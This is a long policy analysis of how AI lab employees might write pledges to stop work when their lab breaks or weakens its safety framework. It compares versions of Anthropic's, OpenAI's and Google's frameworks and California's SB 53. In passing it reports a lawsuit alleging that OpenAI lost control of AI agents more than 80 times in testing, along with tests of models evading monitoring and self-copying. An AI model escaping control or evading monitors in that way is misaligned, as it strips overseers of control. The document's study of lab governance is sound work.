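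OpenAI risks a fine under SB 53 if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, but not simply for breaking its Preparedness Framework. It could still face a penalty for lying about the Preparedness Framework, because the law also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. This gives a lab a reason to keep its firmest promises out of the framework it can be fined for breaking. OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", which is consistent with that incentive but doesn't prove the company acted on it.

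### The same trigger against each document

Suppose an OpenAI employee had made this invented pledge before the release of Astra:

> I will stop work if OpenAI continues with a model that has reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework, without the safeguards the framework requires.

The pledge could refer to either document. The two define the highest cyber threshold in nearly the same words, but the choice between them would have mattered a great deal.

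| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | Critical | Tier 3 |
| OpenAI's published finding on Astra | Critical, on September 1 | No tier in the system card, according to the Midas Project |
| Duty during development | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, then keep risks sufficiently low | No explicit duty to halt |
| Duty before release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
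| Fine for a breach under SB 53 | None for the breach itself | Up to $1 million |

The Preparedness Framework would at least have given signatories an argument for stopping in August, when OpenAI continued some work on Astra before publishing its safeguard standard. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, they would probably have had to wait for the release on September 3 and then show that the remaining risk was unacceptable, even though OpenAI had already decided that its safeguards were good enough.

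A pledge about missing paperwork would have produced a different result. Forlini (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The group said OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, and had not published the required assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. The Midas Project had based its February accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework, but this time it could cite the document OpenAI had written for SB 53.

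OpenAI has a partial defence. Under its framework, it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and doesn't expressly promise to publish them. SB 53 also lets a company put its risk summaries in a system card, so OpenAI could argue that its published tests of cyber skills and of models evading monitoring serve the same purpose under other headings. But the law requires a summary of the assessments made under the statutory framework, and readers can't easily tell which results correspond to which category. Signatories who wanted to walk out over a missing tier would do better to write that condition into the pledge themselves, for example "OpenAI releases a model without publishing its loss-of-control tier", which anyone could check.

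Few people would resign over a missing label, but a missing assessment could still justify a milder action, such as a joint letter. Under the pledge, the decision to stop work would depend on the Preparedness Framework.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No company is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 for breaking its framework. The closest case is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face, as the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already subpoenaed the company. The title page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But unfair competition includes unlawful business practices,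 so a violation of SB 53 could support that claim.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the unfair competition claim succeeds, a lab that advertises a precaution it doesn't take could be liable for deceiving people, even if the precaution was voluntary. Labs may then have to take their voluntary safety promises more seriously, though they might also promise less.

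The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the SB 53 maximum for a single violation. But a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company much more than either penalty.

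OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The suit came four months after the attack, and no court had ruled on the claims when it was reported. Tying a pledge to a court's finding of a breach would provide a neutral judge, but the model in question might be several generations old by the time of the verdict.

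### Whether a lab may weaken its framework

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prevents a lab from making its framework less demanding. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A lab could replace "we will not deploy" with "we will consider delaying", explain within 30 days that its competitors were moving faster, and still comply. Even if the RSP had been Anthropic's statutory framework in February 2026, the company could legally have dropped its promise to pause, because it published the new text and its reasons.

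The laws don't let a lab delete a whole subject, such as thresholds, from its framework or give misleading reasons for a change. Neither law says that a later amendment excuses an earlier breach. The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk still applies when a company changes its thresholds, though the company could decide that more risk is acceptable.

The duty to comply with the framework is another limit, because it covers any rules in the framework about amendments. In its statutory document, OpenAI commits to keeping the text "state-of-the-art". Drastically weakening the framework might break that commitment and so violate SB 53, but the phrase is vague, and OpenAI's own legal staff oversee which updates the commitment requires.

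The state laws might not last either. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. But Fortune (2026) wrote in August that OpenAI itself wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

Employees could ask their lab to add a notice rule to the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, such as 60 days' notice before it weakens any safeguard. The lab would then risk a fine under SB 53 if it skipped the notice. It could still remove the rule later, but it would have to give 60 days' notice first if the rule also covered changes to the notice period or its removal.

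## Tying the pledge to a fixed, dated version

Employees can keep amendments from changing their pledge by naming one dated version of the framework, such as RSP version 2.2 of May 14, 2025. If the lab later deletes a threshold, the pledge still contains it, whereas a notice period would only delay the change. Lawmakers and lenders have long used dated versions in the same way.

### How lawmakers and lenders fix a text

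A statute often relies on a document that someone else wrote, such as an engineering code. The legislature can adopt the code as it stood on a certain date or with any later amendments. In *Hassett v. Welch* (1938), the US Supreme Court applied the traditional rule that a statute adopting specific provisions of another does not adopt later changes to them. Federal agencies follow a similar rule, in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency that cites an outside publication adopts only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and has to act again to adopt a new one.

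Some laws adopt another text along with its future changes. The Assimilative Crimes Act applies state criminal law on federal land, such as military bases, as that law stands on the day of the offence. The Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), reasoning that Congress was continuously choosing to adopt the states' laws. But some state courts have rejected statutes that adopted a private body's future standards, because the body could change the law without lawmakers' consent. Similarly, a pledge to follow whatever version of the framework is current lets a lab change what its employees have promised without their consent.

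The drawback of a fixed reference is that it goes out of date. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted many industry standards in 1971, and some of those editions stayed in its rules for decades after the industry had replaced them. OSHA reduces the problem by not penalising an employer who follows a newer standard that clearly protects workers at least as well.

Lenders have a similar problem with accounting rules. Suppose a company earning $100 million a year promises its bank to keep its debts below three times its annual earnings. It owes $320 million, so it is in breach. A new accounting rule then removes $40 million of leases from the debts it has to count, and the company is no longer in breach even though it owes the same amount. To prevent this, many US loan agreements let either side ask to renegotiate the limit if a rule change affects it. Until they agree, the borrower keeps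 calculating under the old rules and shows the bank how the old and new figures relate.

The case for freezing the text is stronger for a pledge than for a loan, because a lab writes its own framework, whereas borrowers don't write accounting rules. But a borrower has to supply the reconciliation because it signed the loan contract, and a lab has no such obligation because it is not a party to its employees' pledge.

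### A fixed-text trigger in two sentences

Here is an invented example:

> I will stop work for three months on making Anthropic's models more capable if the company trains or deploys a model past a capability threshold in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 14, 2025) without the safeguards that version requires for that threshold. This promise does not change if the company publishes a later version or makes a later statement about what version 2.2 means.

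The trigger refers only to thresholds and safeguards, because freezing the whole policy would also preserve the provisions that let Anthropic change or relax them. Under version 2.2, the board could amend the text, and the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO settled any unintended ambiguity. In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. A manager could cite that footnote to justify weaker safeguards in any close race with another developer.

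Version 1.0 gave Anthropic less leeway. Anthropic (2023) wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Signing in 2023

If employees had signed this pledge in September 2023, with version 1.0 in place of version 2.2, they would have kept the threshold for self-copying models. Anthropic tested for this threshold with five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The tasks included adding a feature to a web-programming tool and planting a hidden behaviour in a small open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of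 the five.

Anthropic deliberately set this bar low so that the test would give a warning before a model became dangerous. If its attempts are independent, a model that fails nine times out of ten still has about a 65% chance of passing each task (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about a 77% chance of passing at least three.

In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that models at this level didn't need ASL-3 protections, and it didn't activate those protections until May 2025. If a model had passed the tasks in the seven months between, signatories would have had to stop work over a threshold that Anthropic itself no longer thought was right. Some signatories might still have agreed with the threshold, but they would have had trouble persuading colleagues.

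Version 1.0 already had a procedure for false alarms. If a model passed a test that turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would pause training, confirm that the model wasn't close to dangerous, write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. A pledge tied to the fixed text would not include the amendment, so signatories would be enforcing a stricter rule than the one Anthropic had made.

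The tests would also have become outdated. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially". One relied on the company's 2023 software interface, and another on a particular open model from that period. Anthropic also planned to replace any task that appeared in a model's training data, which is quite likely for tasks published online.

### Signing in 2025

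Version 2.2 is a better text to tie the pledge to because it puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it has to act as though the model had crossed it. Signatories would only have to argue that the company's case was inadequate.

They could have made that argument in February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 under version 2.2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had "roughly reached" the benchmark scores below which the company could easily have ruled out a need for ASL-4. Because benchmarks were no longer enough to decide, Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that 16 employees were surveyed. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*,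 thought the system for making these findings had broken down, though he agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3.

Signatories who thought 16 opinions were too few could have treated the model as past the lower research threshold, which was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Even then, they would have had no obvious missing safeguard to point to. That threshold required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had activated, and a written case about misaligned models, which the company intended its sabotage risk report to provide.

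The higher research threshold requires stronger security, at least ASL-4, which means protecting model weights from theft by states. Anthropic set this threshold at an observed or projected 1,000-fold rise, within one year, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. It estimated the normal yearly rise at about 35-fold, the product of 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold gains in algorithms and 3-fold gains from improvements after training. Two normal years would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

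In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research in its current policy. It had probably crossed the old policy's threshold too. The new test requires double the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and that pace can hardly be slower than the 2018–2024 average used in the old test. The old test also doesn't require AI to be the cause of the faster progress. However, the new test measures overall AI capabilities, while the old one measures effective compute. Converting between them would probably require private figures, and Anthropic doesn't let outside reviewers publish a model's cost or size.

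Anthropic probably lacked the required safeguard, which was security against the best-resourced attackers. Its July 2026 RSP treats such security as a subject for exploratory research, and Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to have it ready in time without something like a pause. A pledge tied to version 2.2 would therefore probably have obliged staff to stop work in November, while a pledge tied to the current text could easily have failed to take effect.

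Whether that counts in favour of a fixed text depends on why Anthropic dropped the requirement. Employees who think it did so to avoid an inconvenient pause would want the pledge to take effect. Those who agree with Karnofsky that the requirement was unachievable would be walking out over the removal of a safeguard they considered a mistake. They would also be enforcing a standard that Anthropic never finished writing. Version 2.2 promised to explain ASL-4 "in a future update", and a pledge that excludes later versions also excludes any explanation they contain.

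### When the lab stops using the old terms

The main weakness of a fixed text is that a lab publishes evidence about its current thresholds, which may differ from those in the text. For example, Version 2.2 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy, has categories for chemical and biological weapons but none for radiological or nuclear ones. Signatories worried that a model could help a state build a nuclear weapon would have found no assessment of that danger in the report's main findings.

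Even where the subjects match, the criteria differ. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialist a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests run by people, in which models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. This is some evidence that the model was also below the old threshold. But under version 2.2, a model could also cross the threshold by "substantially accelerating existing processes", which it might do without replacing any specialist.

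Version 2.2 makes this problem worse by putting the burden of proof on the company. It requires a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Once Anthropic stopped assessing its models against the old thresholds, a strict signatory could argue by August 2026 that the company had not made the required case and must be treated as having crossed every threshold. A lenient signatory could reply that without evidence of a crossing there was no reason to stop. Neither would have learned anything new about the models, and the strict signatory would be responding to the rewriting of the framework.

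A pledge that relies on the lab's reports should also specify the edition. When METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, it published two reviews, one of the version it received and one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Evidence about safeguards is more likely than evidence about capabilities to stay relevant when a framework's terms change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access.

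Signatories could have compared this gap with either old version. Version 1.0 extended automated detection to internal use by Anthropic and its distribution partners, so the gap looks like a breach. Version 2.2 let Anthropic relax safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic could argue that vetting by outside vendors met that condition, but it would have to show that the vetting was as effective as the filters. Under either version, signatories would have learned of the gap about four months after it ended, so a pledge also needs to specify whether a past breach still counts.

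### Expiry dates

The simplest way to deal with a text going out of date is to let the pledge expire. If employees had signed a one-year pledge the day version 1.0 took effect, it would have ended in September 2024, about a month before Anthropic dropped the self-copying threshold. They would have avoided enforcing a rule the company no longer thought necessary.

The same one-year term would have been too short for employees who signed when version 2.2 took effect, because their pledge would have ended on May 14, 2026, almost six months before Anthropic's finding on automated research. A two-year term would have covered that finding, but it would also have kept the self-copying threshold in effect until September 2025. An expiry date known in advance gives a lab that expects trouble a reason to wait until the pledge expires.

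### Signing again at each new version

Signatories could instead reconsider their pledge whenever the lab publishes a new version. They would then never have to enforce a text they no longer believed in, and they could benefit from improvements. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has replaced simple threshold definitions with more specific ones, which colleagues might find easier to apply.

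The drawback is that people drop out. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times. Suppose 100 employees had signed the original version and a tenth of those remaining had dropped out at each revision. Only 59 would have been left after the fifth revision, in April 2026, which is too few if a walk-out needs 60. After the eighth, 43 would have been left. Some people would have dropped out through oversight or fatigue, without having changed their minds. A lab could also shrink the group by making frequent minor amendments, even if it didn't intend to.

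The pledge could reduce these losses by keeping people bound to the old text until they sign the new one. But the group might then split between versions, with 50 people on version 2.2 and 40 on version 3.0, and neither side large enough to act alone.

### Freezing only a few clauses

Employees could also tie the pledge to only those clauses they could still check after the company rewrites the framework. A pledge might require the company to run its weapons filters on all traffic to models under ASL-3 protection, including traffic from contractors. It might also use the estimate in version 2.2 that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees working on security or related tasks. Anthropic gave this figure only as an expectation, but staff could estimate the proportion themselves, and a large fall would be a warning.

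A short list covers fewer dangers, and the company could respect every clause on it while neglecting everything else. Signatories would also have to agree on which clauses to keep, which brings back some of the argument that borrowing the framework was meant to avoid. Filters may become obsolete too. The pledge could follow OSHA's example and accept a newer safeguard that clearly protects at least as well, but someone would have to decide whether a given safeguard qualifies.

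None of these changes would make the lab publish evidence in the old terms. Employees could ask Anthropic to answer the old threshold questions for a year after each rewrite, but the company could refuse. They could gather some evidence themselves for the lower research threshold, which compares a model with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Many signatories know that job well, and 100 of them could repeat the survey that the company ran with 16 people. The company could object that people who sign a safety pledge are more worried than their colleagues. Few signatories would also be qualified to answer the same question about weapons.

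## Using a weakening of the framework as the trigger

Employees could make the rewriting of the framework itself the trigger, because a lab can't easily hide that it has written a new one, even if it stops publishing evidence in the old one's terms. On February 24, 2026, anyone at Anthropic could read version 3.0 of the RSP and see that the promise to pause was gone, without needing a test result or a security review. This trigger can also take effect before the company trains any model that the old text would have stopped. But signatories still have to agree that the new text is weaker.

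### Four draft wordings

These invented pledges all begin "I will stop work on making my employer's models more capable for one month if the company ..." and end differently.

| Trigger | How the sentence ends |
|---|---|
| Any amendment | "... changes its safety framework in any way." |
| Listed clause | "... removes or relaxes any clause on the attached list." |
| Overall weakening | "... adopts a version that a panel of five signatories judges less demanding, on the whole, than the one it replaces." |
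| Unexplained amendment | "... amends its framework without giving all three of these: 30 days' notice, a comparison with the old text, and its reasons." |

The any-amendment trigger requires no judgment, but it would take effect often. Anthropic says it has always intended the RSP to be "a living document", and five new versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. If signatories had stopped work for 30 days after each new version, they would have been stopped for 144 of the 164 days between February 24 and August 7, counting overlapping days once.

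For the listed-clause trigger, signatories copy out the exact words they care about and attach them to the pledge. The overall-weakening trigger covers clauses nobody thought to list, but somebody has to weigh the changes that strengthen the framework against those that weaken it. The unexplained-amendment trigger concerns only procedure, so a lab could abolish its whole framework without activating it, provided that the lab gave notice, showed the changes and explained them.

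### Ten revisions tested

The table applies the four triggers to ten past revisions. The signatories are again hypothetical.

For the listed clause, the table assumes that signatories listed only the lab's main promise to stop. At Anthropic, this was the promise not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards and, after February 2026, the promises to delay that replaced it. At OpenAI, it was the rule against deploying a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. At Google, it was the company's statement that it would put work on hold.

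No lab appears to have given 30 days' notice of any of these texts, so all ten would have set off the unexplained-amendment trigger as drafted. The last column therefore leaves out notice and shows only whether the lab published a comparison or list of changes and gave reasons.

| Revision | Any amendment | Listed promise to stop | Less demanding on the whole | No comparison or no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
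| RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Not met |
| RSP 2.1 (March 2025) | Met | Not met | Disputed | Not met |
| RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| RSP 3.0 (February 2026) | Met | Met | Disputed | Not met |
| RSP 3.2 (April 2026) | Met | Not met | Not met | Disputed |
| RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Met | Not met | Disputed | Not met |
| Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Met | Met | Disputed | Not met |
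| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | Met | Met | Disputed | Disputed |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Met | Met | Disputed | Met |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A trigger that responds to any amendment produces false alarms. For example, in version 3.2 of its framework, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. Signatories would have had to stop work over a change that most of them presumably wanted.

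The listed-clause trigger does better because it catches version 3.0 and the point at which each of the other two labs softened its promise to stop. But it fires whether a lab abandons a good rule or replaces a bad one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's old scoring method "totally inadequate", yet signatories would have stopped work to defend a limit that relied on that method.

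It is disputed whether version 2.0 of the RSP "relaxes" Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic retained the promise but, as GovAI points out, widened the exception that applies when rivals are reckless, so the answer depends on whether the exception is part of the promise. Signatories could settle this beforehand by listing the exceptions along with the promise.

A short list also misses some weakenings. In versions 2.2 and 3.4, Anthropic kept its promises to stop but changed a definition they relied on. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and version 3.4 raised the research threshold at which a model counts as "highly capable". In a smaller example, version 2.0 dropped a commitment to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level against "distillation", in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic explained that these models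 had not reached harmful thresholds. Signatories could list the definitions and security standards too, but then almost any clarification would start an argument.

### Why the overall judgment is so often disputed

The overall-weakening trigger gives no clear answer in seven of the ten cases. The labs' own accounts don't help, because each lab presents its revisions as improvements. Anthropic, for example, introduced version 3.0 as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date". Outside readers disagree. thezvi objected strongly when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the removal "seems right". It also says the new text is better organised and rightly addresses misaligned models inside the company, but is too vague to be much of a commitment.

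The same people can also change their minds. GovAI's two reviewers of version 3.0 had a "rather negative" first reaction, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely, noting that Anthropic had weakened only its promises about future protections and had not lowered any already in place. A panel that voted in the first week might have called a walk-out that it would have opposed a month later.

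A made-up example shows how this happens even when people agree on the facts. Two panel members both think that ending the pause weakened the RSP, and that the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap strengthened it. One scores the three changes −8, +3 and +2, for a total of −3. The other scores them −4, +4 and +2, for a total of +2, so the two vote differently.

Version 2.2 is the only clear case of weakening, because Anthropic made just one substantive change, and it required less of the company. The change was also small and had a reasonable argument behind it, so few people would have resigned over it. If Anthropic had also made one minor improvement in that version, people might have disputed even this case.

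### How a trade treaty defines weakening

Governments have also written rules against weakening standards. In the Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020, the European Union and the United Kingdom each kept the right to change their own laws, but each feared that the other would gain an advantage by lowering labour or environmental standards. They therefore agreed to a set of "non-regression" articles. Article 387, on labour, forbids either side to "weaken or reduce" its levels of protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties".

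The rule's baseline is the law in place when the UK's transition period ended on December 31, 2020. The rule applies to the level of protection that a side's laws provide "overall" in each of five areas, such as health and safety at work. A government can therefore drop one safety rule if the rest of its safety law makes up for it, but it apparently can't make up for weaker safety law by giving workers better rights to be consulted. The rule doesn't cover changes that make no difference to trade or investment.

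The treaty has no scale for measuring a labour standard, so two lawyers could disagree about the overall effect of the same reforms. For greenhouse gases, it uses the EU's target of a 40% cut by 2030, which is much easier to check. The required effect can also be very hard to prove. In 2017, under a similar clause in a trade agreement with Central America, a panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws in some cases. It still rejected the US complaint because the United States had not proved a sustained pattern of failure that affected trade.

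Signatories could use the treaty's method to improve the overall-weakening trigger:

> ... adopts a version that a panel of five signatories judges less demanding than the May 14, 2025 version in any of these areas: when the company must stop, which dangers have thresholds, which safeguards the company must have, and what it tells its staff.

Judging each area separately would settle some of the disputed cases. Under this wording, Anthropic couldn't offset the lost promise to pause with better reports, so version 3.0 would meet the trigger. Even GovAI, which reads the change more favourably, accepts that the promise was gone. The fixed date would also stop a lab from weakening its framework through a series of changes that each look trivial compared with the previous version. But the panel would have to keep using a text that others have stopped using. AGORA's catalogue entry for Google's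 first framework, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, already lists it as "now defunct".

Adding a requirement that the amendment have a practical effect would be riskier. The trigger might, for example, apply only if the amendment "lets the company train or release a model it would otherwise have held back". Version 3.0 let Anthropic do so in principle, but Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, so a manager could argue that the amendment had no effect. By the time signatories could prove otherwise, the company would have trained the model, and the trigger would have lost the advantage of taking effect early.

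Anthropic has its own non-regression rule, which covers its practices rather than the text of its framework. Besides disclosing where its practice departs from its last Risk Report, Anthropic says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The latest report therefore provides a baseline, but "strong attempt" and "significantly" are as hard to measure as the treaty's levels of protection.

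### What a rule about procedure would catch

The unexplained-amendment trigger is easier to use, but it gives odd results. It doesn't apply to version 3.0, the revision that upset people most, because Anthropic published a post explaining the rewrite. It might apply to version 3.2, whose changelog entry lists three improvements without saying why Anthropic made them.

The clearest case is Google's version 3.0, which came without a list of changes. Version 2.0 is disputed because Google explained why it had dropped its autonomy threshold, but that was only one of several changes. Signatories could have compared the versions themselves, since Google DeepMind lists all four with their dates on its website.

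The result also depends on how complete the comparison has to be. Anthropic's entry for version 2.0 lists "the most notable changes" but leaves out the wider exception to the pause. In the July 2026 entry, Anthropic explains why steady progress wouldn't meet the research threshold, but doesn't mention that a model now has to beat a second measure of past progress. OpenAI's change log omits the narrower testing of fine-tuned models, and Google's 2026 list omits the removal of the level for deceptive models. If the pledge required the lab to list and explain every substantive change, all four revisions would meet the trigger.

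GovAI also notes that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories in version 3.0 without explaining why in the policy. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report*, by contrast, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. Signatories could ask for such a section in every Risk Report, with an entry for each deleted clause.

A procedural rule is therefore better suited to a mild response. Employees might reasonably refuse to help announce a new framework until the company has published a full comparison with the old one. A month's stoppage over an incomplete changelog would look absurd to colleagues and could make them less willing to join a later walkout over something serious.

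### Whether the trigger punishes candour

A weakening trigger penalises a lab for admitting that it no longer intends to keep a promise. GovAI describes three options that Anthropic had in February 2026: keep the pause commitment and actually pause when the time came, keep the commitment but use the exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI prefers the third option, but only that option meets the listed-clause trigger. A company that wanted to avoid a walk-out would therefore have had a reason to keep the promise on paper and rely on the exception.

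OpenAI's record suggests this concern is realistic. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored the promises it made in the beta version of the framework about independent audits and fine-tuned models. The commentary calls the later, looser clause on outside review "weaker but more honest". The broken promises would not have set off a weakening trigger, but OpenAI would have been penalised for bringing its text closer to its practice.

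Employees can reply that candour is worth less if the lab is only announcing that it has removed a protection. GovAI itself worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If a lab can weaken its framework without consequences, its rivals have more reason to do the same. Signatories could also reduce the penalty for honesty by responding mildly when a lab weakens the text and reserving the severe response for when it breaks a promise still in the text.

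The trigger could also discourage useful revisions to the framework. To avoid this, signatories might wait 30 days before acting and vote on whether to exempt the amendment. The delay would give them time for the kind of second look that changed GovAI's view, and it would give the company an incentive to explain the change to its staff. It would also give managers a month to pressure doubtful colleagues. Signatories would have to accept that some changes they disliked would get through.

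### Whether it leads labs to write vaguer promises

If employees will act when a promise is weakened, a company is safest making weak promises from the start. A weakening trigger would pose little risk to Google today, because its framework no longer mentions a hold and mostly describes judgments the company will make. Anthropic would face much more risk, because it has specifically committed to keeping its weapons filters as strong as they are now. A company writing a new framework might notice this difference, and OpenAI is currently rewriting its own.

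The incentive to write vague promises has limits. They earn a lab less credit from recruits, customers and regulators, and California requires the largest developers to address a set list of subjects in their statutory frameworks. But a lab may still prefer vagueness if weakening a specific promise could lead staff to leave.

Signatories could make it less risky for the lab to try out a specific promise by giving each new clause a one-year trial period. The lab could withdraw the clause during that year without consequences, and the clause would go on the list only afterward. OpenAI's limit on releasing models above medium risk lasted about 16 months and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, so the pledge would have protected both. Google softened its statement about a hold after less than nine months, which it could have done without consequences.

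A drawback of a trial period is that a lab could withdraw each promise in its eleventh month and publish a slightly different one. Signatories would then have to decide whether the replacement was a new clause or the old one reworded. But doing this repeatedly would give the lab's staff a clear reason to distrust it.

### Weakening a framework without changing a word

A lab can make its framework less demanding without amending it. In a note in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI limited a safeguard to models with long-range autonomy but left the framework's text unchanged. None of the four triggers would have covered that note unless the pledge counted official interpretations as amendments.

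A lab can also put weaker rules in a separate document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". Calvin says this document has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Adding it removed nothing from the RSP, so it wouldn't have activated a pledge triggered by amendments to the RSP. But it may have given Anthropic a less demanding legal standard to meet.

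Anthropic can also change goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without amending the RSP, although it says it will try not to lower goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Extending the trigger to the Roadmap would catch such changes but create false alarms. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic removed its goal on finding ways round its own filters because it had finished the work. A pledge that treated every deletion as a weakening would have penalised the company for completing that goal.

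A lab could leave every testing promise in its framework unchanged but assign too few people to do the tests. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. Employees could then add the figure to their list and check it. The EU and the UK dealt with a similar problem by counting failure to enforce the law effectively as weakening it. They also allowed each government reasonable discretion over how it uses its inspectors, and an AI lab would surely want the same discretion over its engineers.

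Practice can also improve without an amendment. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 Anthropic used a six-week delay in training to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects, which no amendment required. A trigger that depends only on the text would miss improvements in practice as well as failures. It would also have missed Anthropic's finding that month that it had met its research threshold, which also required no amendment. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news digest, relays a claim that the wording in the company's share filing changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met". If so, that change mattered more than most of the amendments to the RSP.

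### Whether changed words justify a walk-out

Version 3.0 made nobody less safe on the day it took effect, because the ASL-3 protections stayed on and the promise it removed was not holding back any model. An engineer who resigned that day would have given up a great deal over something that might never happen. Nine months later, the company held back new models even though nothing in writing required it to.

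The argument for acting anyway is that a promise to stop is most useful if made before it is needed. By the time a dangerous model exists, the company has spent the money, its rivals are close behind and its staff are used to the new rules. GovAI also points out that under the old RSP, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. This makes weaker safeguards more likely in a close race, even if it has no effect today.

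This is a good reason to object early, but not necessarily to resign early. A joint statement, a formal question to the board or a refusal to work on one project would also show the company that its staff had noticed. Signatories would give up less by taking these steps, so more of them would probably take part. The company would also have time to restore the clause while signatories could still threaten to resign.

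### Pairing a listed clause with a trigger on conduct

Signatories could treat a weaker text as a warning and keep the stoppage for a dangerous act. An invented pledge might read:

> If my employer removes or relaxes a clause on the attached list, I will join a public statement within 30 days asking it to restore the clause or to keep reporting whether it would be in breach of the original clause. If my employer does something that a listed clause forbade on the day I signed, even if it has since changed that clause, then for three months I will do no work on making its models more capable.

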